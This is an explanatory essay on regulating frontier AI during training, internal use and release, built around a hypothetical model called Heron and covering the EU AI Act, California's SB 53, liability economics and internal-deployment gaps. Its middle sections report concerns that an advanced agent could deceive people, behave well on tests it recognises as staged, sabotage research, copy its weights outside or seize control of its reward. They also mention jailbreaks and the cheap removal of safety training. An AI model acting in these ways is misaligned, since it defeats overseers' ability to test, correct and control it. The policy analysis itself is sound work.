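# Regulating the Development and the Deployment of AI: Enforcing Rules During Training, and What Disclosure Can Do

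## The stages of an AI model's life and where rules can attach

AI regulation consists of the laws and official powers that governments use to limit how companies build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, how they offer them to others, and what people do with them. Much of it now concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A few companies train these models at great expense. A single model can write software, answer chemistry questions and complete long tasks on a computer. Governments worry that such a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a power company's network, or act in ways its makers did not intend.

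Two laws come up constantly in this debate. The European Union published its AI Act in July 2024, and the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) gives August 2028 as the date the law takes full effect. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called SB 53, in September 2025.

A lawmaker who wants to regulate an AI model has to choose when the rules apply. For months the model is a set of unfinished files inside a company. The company's own staff may then use it for months more before anyone else can. To illustrate the stages, suppose a company plans a language model called Heron, with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output). The company will train it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

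### Before training: how big is the run?

The company has to reserve its chips in advance, so it knows roughly how large the training run will be before the run starts. Laws use that size to decide which models they cover. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the usual estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training computation, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from how training works. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct the error. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. For Heron:

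6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" unless its maker can show otherwise, and so falls under the Act's heavier duties on risk. Heron is well over that threshold. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, according to AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025), and Heron reaches little more than a third of it.

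A company can also count operations from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips actually achieve. In one example, the Commission assumes chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would finish training Heron in about twelve weeks.

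The European Commission tolerates an error of 30% in the estimate, which would not move Heron across either line, but the rules on what computation a company must include could. Both laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU also counts the computation used to make private artificial training data, including data the company discards, but does not count testing. If later training added another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, Heron would reach the Californian line. Computation is only a rough sign of what a model can do, and the Commission itself calls it an "imperfect proxy".

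### From random numbers to a public download

Pre-training begins with 400 billion random numbers, the model's weights. The training program feeds in text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this across 15 trillion tokens. Engineers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. A late checkpoint can continue almost any text plausibly and contains a great deal of knowledge, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline requests. Only the company's staff can examine it. A rule at this stage could require the company to tell a regulator about the run, guard the files against theft, or build an off switch. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers to build the means for a full shutdown before they began training. Howard (2024), in *What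 policy makers need to know about AI*, objected that a model in training is a list of numbers that does nothing until someone connects it to something.

Post-training makes the text predictor useful. Engineers fine-tune it by continuing its training on smaller, chosen sets of examples. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program rewards the good attempts. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn through reinforcement learning to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants. Howard wrote in mid-2024 that the first stage generally took more than 99% of the computation, but companies have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning.

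By the end of post-training, Heron exists in several versions. One is the base model from pre-training, and another is the assistant that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. There may well be a "helpful-only" version too, which complies with any request. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that AI companies often use such versions for their own research. The European Commission treats all these versions as one model, whose lifecycle covers the large pre-training run and everything the same company does to the model afterwards. A rule on post-training could require the company to keep records of the process, or to train refusals into any version that leaves the research team.

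Testing overlaps with these other stages. It produces a written record of what the model can do, such as whether it gives real help with a pathogen or gets around the controls on it. The company's testers and any outside evaluators it invites see the results, but nobody else learns of a failed test unless the company reports it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed as minimum standards that developers test for dangerous capabilities and controllability, let independent experts examine the model, and use the results to decide whether and how to release it. A law could require any of these steps.

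Then, often before the tests are complete, the company starts using Heron internally. Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, with no access for outsiders. Kwon and Casper distinguish it from development, when people are still building the tool and it is not yet in use. The internal version of Heron may have weaker safeguards and far wider permissions than the public one. It might read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs, including runs for its own successor.

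Outsiders see almost none of this. Users, researchers, journalists and competitors can all examine a public product, but they learn about an internal one only what the company chooses to tell them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that far less is known about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on public releases. Models used only internally can still contribute to harm outside the company. When OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, a research model that OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role, according to the OpenAI report that Andrš (2026) discusses in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. A rule at this stage could require regular reports, as SB 53 does. Large developers must send a state office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic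 risk from internal use, by default every three months.

The company next releases Heron through a paid service. The weights stay on the company's servers, and customers send requests through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software call the model. Outsiders can now see how Heron behaves, but not its weights or training data. The company can still filter requests, close an account, retrain the model or withdraw it, so a rule can require monitoring and repairs after release as well as documents before it.

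Publishing the weights ends that control. Anyone can then copy, study, run and retrain Heron, which is a file of about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Retraining can be quick. Howard gives the example of Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model whose makers had tuned it to give the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and Xinjiang. Other developers changed those answers by fine-tuning the model for about 0.03% of the original training time. Their version described Taiwan as a sovereign state with a disputed status, and it described the mass detention of Uyghurs, which the original had called a lie. The same method removes refusals. No order to the company can recall the copies, so any condition on the model itself has to take effect before publication.

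### Three kinds of rule, and one slippery word

A development rule is a legal duty or limit that applies while a company is building, training or testing a model. The EU's duty to notify is an example. If the company behind Heron plans to offer the model in the EU, the European Commission expects the company to estimate the training computation before the large run starts. Because the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the Commission also expects the company to notify it within two weeks.

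A deployment rule applies when the company makes the model available to people outside it, whether as a paid service or as a download. If Heron had crossed 10^26 FLOP, SB 53 would have required the company to publish a transparency report on its website by the day of release. The report would have had to state the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. A company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would also have had to include a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk.

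A use rule governs what people do with an AI system, whoever built it. Howard points out that many such rules are old, since stealing or making illegal drugs with the help of an AI model is already a crime. These rules bind the user, regardless of the size of the training run. The AI Act's list of banned practices, which has applied since February 2025, binds people who use AI systems as well as those who sell them.

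Writers on AI policy use "deployment" to mean different things. Howard, writing for the research company Answer.AI, complained that SB 1047 used both "deploy" and "release" without defining either. He proposed that "release" should mean giving the weights and code to someone else, and "deployment" running a system that uses them. By his definitions, OpenAI had deployed GPT-4o through ChatGPT without releasing it, and a company that runs a model only for its own staff has also deployed it. Under SB 53, by contrast, deploying a model means making it available to a third party.

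The choice of definition determines what a rule covers. A duty on "deployment" in Howard's sense would cover Heron's internal use and the paid service, but not the publication of its weights. The same duty in the Californian sense would cover the paid service and the published weights but not internal use, which is why SB 53 deals with internal use in separate clauses. Internal deployment also fits badly into any division between development and deployment, because the company may still be training the model while using it for real work.

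### What a regulator can do

At each of these stages a government has much the same tools to choose from:

- Disclosure: the company must give specified information to a regulator or the public, but needs no permission to go ahead.
- Registration: the company must enter itself or its model on an official list, so that the regulator knows whom to ask.
- Audit: someone independent of the company checks its models or records against a standard.
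- Approval: the company may not train or release a model until the regulator agrees.
- Liability: the company must pay for harm after the event, which gives it a reason to take care beforehand.

Registration, audits, direct evaluation and licensing differ in how much the regulator has to know. New York's RAISE Act of December 2025 requires developers to register, but Kwon and Casper observe that registration identifies the developers and not the systems they run internally. An auditor sees more, and an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The enacted law requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. In the EU, the Commission has had the power since August 2026 to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to *The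 EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan 2026). Anderljung and colleagues went further and considered licences for deployment and possibly for development, but warned that heavy rules could stifle innovation.

Liability requires less knowledge in advance, but a court has to decide whose model caused the harm. Under SB 1047, by Howard's account, the original developer would have escaped liability once someone else had fine-tuned the model using more than 25% of the original computation. Fine-tuning in the Qwen 2 example used about 0.03%, so the original developer would have remained liable for behaviour that others had trained into the model.

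### Rules on the product and rules on the process

A simple requirement on the product is that a company must not release a model that helps people commit crimes. Someone must still decide which crimes count and how much help is too much. But the requirement concerns one version of Heron on one day, so a regulator can write down a set of tests and a passing mark, and the company either passes or fails.

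The corresponding requirement on the research process is that at no point in training may Heron be both capable of helping with crimes and unsafe. In symbols, for every moment t in training:

capability(t) < c, or safety(t) ≥ s

The drafter now needs two measures and two limits, c and s, and must also decide how often to test, because nobody can run a full set of tests after each of the many thousands of small updates in a training run. Capability is also hard to measure because the result depends on how hard the testers try. A base model may answer a question about explosives badly, then answer it well after a few hours of fine-tuning.

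A more basic difficulty is that Heron picks up much of its knowledge in pre-training and learns to refuse only afterwards. If "safe" means that the model declines harmful requests, any sufficiently capable model breaks the rule at the end of pre-training, and so does every helpful-only version that the company keeps for research. The rule would nearly ban the ordinary way of building these models, unless developers could keep the dangerous knowledge out of the training data. If "safe" instead means that the files sit on secure servers and only a few people can use them, the rule is workable, but it governs security and staff access, which nobody can check by testing the model.

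Drafters can avoid some of this by regulating the company's conduct instead of the model's condition at each moment. Drug regulators similarly supervise trials as well as the finished medicine. A review board can use judgement where a written limit would be too crude, provided its members know what to look for. The EU has taken a version of this approach. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) explains that providers of the largest models must take "appropriate measures" against systemic risk throughout the model's life, including before it reaches the market. That duty covers a half-trained Heron, but the company and the Commission still have to work out which measures are appropriate at that stage.

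## Arguments from theory: regulating use, release or training

Rules on training are hard to write, so a lawmaker may prefer to regulate only how people use the model. Opponents argue that some of the worst harms could come before the company has any customers. Both sides argue mostly from first principles. Economists studied a closely related choice more than forty years ago.

### The case for regulating use

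*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) sets out the fullest version of this argument. The essay began as a critical review of Anderljung and colleagues' proposal for safety standards and possibly licences, which they had shared with Howard early. Howard argues that a model does nothing until someone connects it to something, so "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". He adds that a language model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer. Nobody knows how to make a computer that nobody can use to send a blackmail threat, and he thinks a general-purpose model that nobody can misuse is just as impossible.

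A company that must guarantee a model's safety can only keep the model to itself and sell access through a narrow, filtered service. Howard's main fear is that the company's own staff can still retrain the full model, study its weights and use it to build the next one faster, while outsiders who want the same power have to steal a copy or spend about $100 million, his 2023 figure, on training their own. He reasons that the rules were unnecessary if AI stalls, but that if it becomes the most powerful technology in history, the rules leave it under the control of a few companies and whichever officials grant the licences.

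*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes a plainer case. No single law governs how companies build computers, Perault writes, but a person who commits a crime with one is still liable. Lawmakers also regulated websites rather than the protocols that carry web pages and email. Laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection contain no exception for AI, so prosecutors mostly need technical training, and agencies need to share information. He argues that development rules would fall hardest on start-ups, which can't put dozens of lawyers on compliance as large companies can.

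Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest because it invests in companies that could become liable. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, told the Center for AI Policy podcast in September 2024 that the firm had generated much of the opposition to SB 1047. Perault could still be right, but he gives no figures for what compliance would cost a start-up. Lawmakers can also exempt small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that an amendment to SB 1047 limited the bill to models that cost at least $100 million in computation to train.

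The burden on open models is harder to avoid. Anyone can fine-tune a published model for any purpose, so its maker cannot give the guarantees that a closed service can, even if the two models are identical. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, complains in *Keep open source free* that the AI Act puts onerous reporting duties on developers who publish their code. He and Yann LeCun want rules for applications, such as a medical device that uses a model, not for the underlying technology.

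Howard also argues that nobody will understand advanced AI until someone builds it, so he wants laws that governments can easily reverse. He thinks there is time, and cites an estimate that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. Progress since 2023 has made that estimate hard to rely on. Uncertainty is also a problem for use rules, because legislators have to guess the dangerous uses in advance. Howard would respond by protecting the likely targets. He would tighten security around equipment such as benchtop DNA printers, and require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it.

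### Harm without a customer

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in January 2025 that a company can endanger the public just by possessing a powerful AI model or using it internally. Someone may steal the weights, an employee may misuse the model, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended during training or internal use, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent any of these. Carmakers and toymakers test the finished product because the main danger is to the customer, but METR compares AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strict security starts long before deployment.

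The risk of theft also makes training harder to undo than release. A company can stop customers from misusing a model by closing the service, and stop staff from misusing it by cutting off their access. But stopping a training run does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights stay on the company's disks unless it deletes them.

Howard accepts many of these facts. He expects thieves and blackmailers to go after the weights, and he worries about insiders with full access. He would respond by giving everyone the model, whereas METR wants it guarded better. His claim that a model is harmless until someone uses it supports his position less than it seems to. Engineers who give an unreleased model real work are using it, and Howard himself counts that as deployment. Reinforcement learning also involves running the model, so a use rule that applied Howard's premise consistently would reach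 far into development. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* recounts that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal evaluation.

METR's remedies are fairly modest. It wants companies to forecast a model's capabilities before training, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and improve security and internal monitoring. It also wants them to publish how they decide whether to scale up, and to protect whistleblowers. Little of this requires a regulator to pass or fail a checkpoint. METR acknowledges one tension in its list, which is that openness about a model removes the partial protection against theft that secrecy provides.

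In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, published by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, David Janků asks governments to define which systems are too risky to develop and to demand safety guarantees before development starts. His evidence only partly supports this. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users, people got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch, and removing a model's safety training could cost as little as $200. Those are failures of released models, and they support monitoring and repair at least as well as limits on training. The unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model supports his case better, because it shows that weights can get out against a company's wishes. Janků also fears that a capable model could recognise a safety test and behave well until it ends.

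### Agents that nobody can test safely

That fear is central to the strongest proposal for a development rule, made in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The paper is about "long-term planning agents", which produce plans and prefer one plan to another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The main example is a system trained by reinforcement learning to pursue distant goals.

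Reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour earns reward, so a very advanced agent will be very good at earning it. People can withhold that reward or switch the agent off. An agent that could seize control of its reward and remove anyone able to interrupt it would get more reward that way than by doing its assigned job. A very advanced agent therefore has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control if it gets the opportunity.

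Suppose Heron's makers want to know whether it would take such an opportunity. If they offer a real one, an agent that takes it has already escaped. If they stage a fake one, an agent that notices will behave well because it must pass the test to be deployed. Cohen said on the podcast that staged tests might succeed for years and be reported in hundreds of papers, then fail on the first agent that recognizes them as staged. He and his co-authors conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this type, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

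The conclusion holds only if its assumptions do. Cohen listed several on the podcast, including that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, that it doesn't rule out in advance that tampering with its reward would be worthwhile, and that some route to taking over exists. Not all agents meet these assumptions, and Cohen has proposed a safer design, an agent in a sealed room that cares only about the reward it earns before the door opens. Experiments would have to show whether commercial training produces anything like a single-minded reward maximiser.

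It is also hard to say which systems the ban would cover. Cohen suggested a list of dangerous capabilities plus a compute threshold, and guessed that the safe level might be 10^30 FLOP or more, over 25,000 times Heron's run. He would exempt systems that only imitate human behaviour. In 2024 he thought chatbots got their abilities mainly from imitation, with some weak reinforcement learning on top. Developers have since used more reinforcement learning, so the exemption would now cover fewer systems. He accepts that the ban would cover some harmless systems.

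*Position* (2025), a later paper on the same kind of agent, rejects training computation as the measure because these agents' abilities come mainly from the computation they use while running. It proposes regulating the sequences of actions that an agent takes on its own. This would shift regulation from training to operation, as Howard wanted, but for different reasons from his.

### What accident economics suggests

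In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) asked when society should rely on lawsuits after an accident and when it should set safety rules beforehand. His answer depends on who knows the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. The question is relevant to the AI debate because Howard rests his case for use rules on liability, and a development rule is safety regulation in Shavell's sense. The match is inexact, since victims can also sue a developer for careless training.

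His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the problem in symbols. A firm spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society wants the firm to minimise

x + p(x) × h

A firm that faces only lawsuits minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the probability that victims sue and y is the firm's assets. If q is less than 1, or y is less than h, the firm takes too little care.

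Some invented figures show how large the gap can be. Suppose that $200 million of extra security and testing would cut the chance of Heron causing a $500 billion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. The expected saving to society is $500 million, so the money is well spent. But the company can lose at most its $100 billion in assets. Even if victims are certain to sue, its expected saving is only $100 million, half of what the precautions cost.

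Liability seems to have the advantage over regulation in using knowledge, because it leaves decisions about care to the firm, which usually knows its own risks best. A regulator who cannot tell firms apart has to set one standard, too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the dangerous ones. The company behind Heron knows more about the training run than any official does. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, likewise assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that developers are best placed to invent safety practices. But they also assume that the risks are poorly understood and that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest.

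Shavell's basic model assumes that firms judge their own risk correctly. He extended it to a case in which the regulator knows something the firm does not, and in that case regulation can correct firms that underestimate the danger. A government might have such knowledge if it held secret intelligence about attempts to make biological weapons.

Liability could also affect how much companies learn about the risks of their systems. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating new risks and disclosing them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue nearly the opposite, that transparency reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. Each may be right about different companies, since a careful company benefits from documenting its precautions,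 while one that suspects a problem may prefer not to investigate.

A strong argument against relying on lawsuits alone is that firms may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. Shavell observed that even a large firm can often cause harm far exceeding its assets. This is a problem for Perault's position, because the start-ups he wants to spare from development rules have the fewest assets to lose in court. Few of them could afford a training run of Heron's size, but many could fine-tune a published model.

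Victims may not sue at all. Shavell was thinking of health and environmental damage, where the harm is spread thinly or hard to trace to its source. Harm from stolen weights can also be hard to trace. If a thief copies Heron, retrains it and uses it in an attack two years later, investigators have to work out which model helped and how the thief got it. Even then, under Howard's approach, the developer would normally be liable for someone else's misuse only if it had been negligent or had clearly contributed. Courts could make up for missed cases by raising damages to h/q, the harm divided by the probability of a suit (Shavell 2008, *liability for accidents*). If half of such cases reached court, the award for Heron's catastrophe would be $1 trillion, ten times what the company owns.

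Administrative cost is a better argument for liability, because courts act only after harm, while a government has to pay inspectors even in years when nothing goes wrong. But when lawsuits do happen, they cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives, according to estimates Shavell cites. And only five to ten companies in the United States do frontier training, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count, so supervising them should cost far less than supervising everyone who uses their models.

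Perault also assumes that leaving matters to the courts is good for innovation. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, show how it can hinder innovation. Courts make mistakes, so firms cannot predict what they will owe, and some stay out of useful activities. Safety standards set in advance can encourage those firms to take part, especially if compliance protects them from being sued.

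In Shavell's model, society usually does best by combining a moderate safety standard with liability. The standard can be lower than it would be under regulation alone, because fear of lawsuits makes the riskier firms do more than the standard requires. Liability adds nothing only when lawsuits are a very weak threat.

Legal scholars disagree about how large a role tort law, the law of compensation for harm, should play in governing frontier AI. In Lawfare, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung give it a subsidiary role, and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one of the two. Weil replies that liability should be central because it makes developers bear the risks that training and deployment impose on others. His case is strongest for harms that victims can trace to a company and that the company can pay for. When a catastrophe would cause more damage than the company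 could pay for, Shavell's conditions favour rules set in advance.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan think both camps want to regulate the wrong thing. They object to rules on use on practical grounds. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI systems that affect decisions such as hiring, and they suggest that an employer might have had to write one just for advertising a job on social media. Rules on use also come too late for a model that learns to deceive people during training, because its users can do little to detect the deception.

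Rules that depend on a model's properties have other gaps. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Some risks do not come from any one model, such as a spy stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging the monitoring system. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would also give companies a reason not to look for those abilities.

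Their alternative is to regulate the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this with banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Medicines rarely change like that once they are on the shelf, so regulators can approve them one at a time. A covered AI company might have to report regularly on major new capabilities in any model it is training, storing or deploying. Nobody would need to decide when an altered model counts as a new one, or when development ends and deployment begins.

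Companies might split their spending between subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such tricks would be obvious. Another objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well below the spending limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still want special rules for the leaders, plus heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, but they admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

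Spending, like computation, is only a proxy for danger. A small team that found a much cheaper training method would fall outside the law just when its work became most important to watch. The definition also depends on whether research aims at abilities comparable to human cognition, which companies and regulators could dispute. SB 53 partly addresses the first problem by starting from a compute threshold and adding a revenue test for its heavier duties.

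Regulating the company determines who answers to the regulator, but not what the company must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave that open, and mention options ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face.

### The size of the risk and the reach of the law

How strict the duties should be depends partly on the size of the risks before release. In the Heron example, the $200 million is well spent if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 2,500. If Howard's premises are right, training itself poses no danger. Cohen and colleagues think training agents above some level of capability would be unacceptably dangerous, but they cannot say exactly where that level is. No company has trained enough frontier models for anyone to tell a risk of 1 in 2,000 from one of 1 in 5,000 by counting accidents.

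It is also unclear whether such rules could be enforced. Shavell's model assumes that every firm meets the safety standard as a condition of operating. Howard thinks this is impossible to ensure for training, because people could link ordinary gaming computers over the internet to train large models, and only surveillance of everyone's machines would stop them. If he is right, the ban that Cohen and colleagues want would stop only the companies willing to obey it, and others could still build the dangerous agents. METR's proposals depend less on monitoring every computer because they apply to a few well-known companies. But a government that made them compulsory would still need a way to check that a company had run the tests and secured the weights.

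## Legal analysis: where existing laws draw the line

A government needs a law that applies inside an AI company before it can check anything there. A variation on the Heron example shows how much current laws differ on this. Suppose extra reinforcement learning brings Heron's training computation to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, just over California's threshold. The company earns several billion dollars a year and never releases the model. It uses Heron internally for eight months to write code, run experiments and help design its successor, then switches it off. Most of the engineers who use Heron work in California, and a few work in New York and Dublin.

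Developers may use a model internally for a long time before releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

### Three gaps and a circular problem

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They argue that all four carry over an assumption from product safety law that a company develops a product and then sells it, and that the danger comes mainly from the sale. Heron is both a working tool and part of a research project, so it fits neither stage well.

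One result is unclear scope. A law may apply at "deployment" without specifying whether internal use counts, or exempt research without defining when research becomes ordinary work.

Another gap is that companies assess their models at fixed moments, while internal models keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that passes an assessment in January. Through February, its engineers fine-tune it daily and connect it to new tools. By March it may be far more capable, but if the company judged each change to be minor, it has no new duty. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, ties reassessment to changes in the model, not to dates. Giving a model more tools can be enough to trigger reassessment, but the company itself judges whether the change has "materially undermined" its earlier case for safety. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act,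 large developers likewise write their own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures.

The remaining gap is that the company knows much more about its models than the regulator does. Kwon and Casper think this creates a circular problem for models that a company uses only internally. A regulator normally establishes that a law covers a company, then demands information, then checks compliance. Coverage depends on facts such as the amount of training computation and what the company does with the model. If nobody outside uses the model, only the company knows those facts, and the regulator cannot compel the company to reveal them until it has shown that the law applies.

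AIREA is their clearest example. The bill would require anyone developing an advanced AI system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" to join a Department of Energy evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. It would also bar developers who do not comply from deploying their systems, which it defines as giving access outside the developer's custody. Heron's maker would arguably have to take part, though it could dispute that a research tool is for use in commerce. But the department would have to know about Heron before it could ask for the files, and a ban on deployment would not deter a company that does not plan to deploy. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could violate the requirement for years without anyone noticing, unless an employee reported it.

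The problem is less severe for well-known companies. So few American companies do frontier training that an official could reasonably write to each of them and ask what it is running internally. An unknown company is much harder to find. Lawmakers can also avoid this problem by requiring companies to report without being asked, as the EU does with its notification duty and New York with registration. The regulator then knows whom to question, but still has to take the answers largely on trust.

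Kwon and Casper suggest two ways to draw a better line. Duties could depend on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. That would cover Heron, but the regulator would again depend on the company's description. Alternatively, duties could begin once a model has used a set amount of computation in operation. That would be harder to evade, but a heavily used, harmless model could cross the limit before a dangerous one.

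These papers draw their evidence from the wording of laws and bills, which shows where a company could escape supervision. They do not document any company that has done so.

### The EU AI Act: a model that never reaches the market

The AI Act does not state whether it covers internal deployment. Much of the dispute comes from the difference between a model, which is the trained set of weights, and a system, which is the model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it do things. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market or put them "into service", but for general-purpose models the article mentions only placing on the market.

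Pistillo, who works at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, set out the arguments on both sides. His best starting point for arguing that the law covers internal use is Article 3(11), which defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use, either to someone else or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The company appears to supply Heron for its own use when it connects Heron to its private code and gives the Dublin engineers access.

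If the company kept Heron away from Dublin, Article 3(11) would be harder to apply. Pistillo then considers Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign companies when people use a system's output in the EU. For example, the Dublin office might run an experiment that Heron designed in California. Pistillo adds that nobody yet knows how courts will interpret "in the Union".

These arguments bring the system under the Act, but the Act's duties on systemic risk apply to the general-purpose model. A reading that covered only the system would therefore leave out the duties that matter most here. The company would point out that it never placed Heron on the market. It could also cite Article 3(63), whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market.

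Pistillo's answer relies on Recital 97. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which can help a court interpret an article but cannot override one. Under this recital, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A frontier model needs tools and permissions to do serious work, so nearly every important internal use involves a system. Pistillo adds that, on the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover an in-house system built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on the company's most capable model.

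Pistillo also considers a more direct reading, under which any use in a company's own business would count as placing on the market. He doubts this reading because it would leave almost no difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

Another sentence of Recital 97 is the hardest text to reconcile with his position. He puts it in a footnote, but it deserves more attention because it deals directly with internal use. It lifts the duties for models that a company uses for "purely internal processes", provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and nobody's rights are affected. The European Commission uses the same test in its guidelines. Its examples of placing on the market include internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affects the rights of people in the EU.

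For Heron, then, much depends on whether building the successor is essential to a product. If the company sells the successor, the Commission has a good argument that it is. The company could reply that its engineers would have built the same model without Heron, only more slowly. If the successor, like Heron, stays inside the company, it is hard to identify any product.

### Two exemptions for research

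Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development. Heron does research all day, so the company would certainly argue that the exemption applies.

Pistillo thinks the exemption for scientific research is narrow. Research must be the model's sole purpose, and Recital 25 keeps other AI systems under the Act even if people use them for research. The same recital treats "product-oriented" research separately. The Act defines neither kind of research, so he borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research, while finding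 ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

Pistillo points out several weaknesses in the analogy. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but plainly a scientific project. A general discovery about how models learn may go straight into a commercial product. Scientific research is also a broad category in the EU's data protection law, covering technological development and privately funded work, and a company could cite that law in its defence. Heron would probably still fail the test, because its makers built it as a general-purpose model and are using it to make a better one.

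Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The company might claim that all eight months were development, but Pistillo separates work on a model from work done with it. The exemption covers the engineers' work on Heron before they begin to rely on it. Once Heron is writing code for its successor, the company has put Heron into service, even though the successor is still in development. He concedes it is unclear how much of the earlier work, such as pre-training or fine-tuning, the exemption covers.

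### When the EU's duties start

The exemption in Article 2(8) seems to conflict with the European Commission's view that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and continues through its development, availability on the market and use. The Commission expects companies to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout this lifecycle, with more thorough checks before key decisions.

Pistillo separates the question of whether the Act covers a model at all from the question of how early the duties begin for a model it does cover. If the company means to sell Heron in the EU, the duties begin in pre-training. If the company will only ever use Heron internally, there may be no market event to bring it under the Act. But a company may train a model for internal use only and decide a year later to sell it, when it is too late for checks during training.

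How the company builds the successor could also matter, because the Commission counts a company's later work on a model as part of the same lifecycle. If the successor is Heron with more training, or a smaller model distilled from Heron (trained to imitate its outputs), the Commission might well treat the two as one model. Heron's eight months of internal work would then belong to the lifecycle of a model that reached the market. If the engineers train the successor from scratch, it is more likely to count as a new model, and Heron's status remains in doubt.

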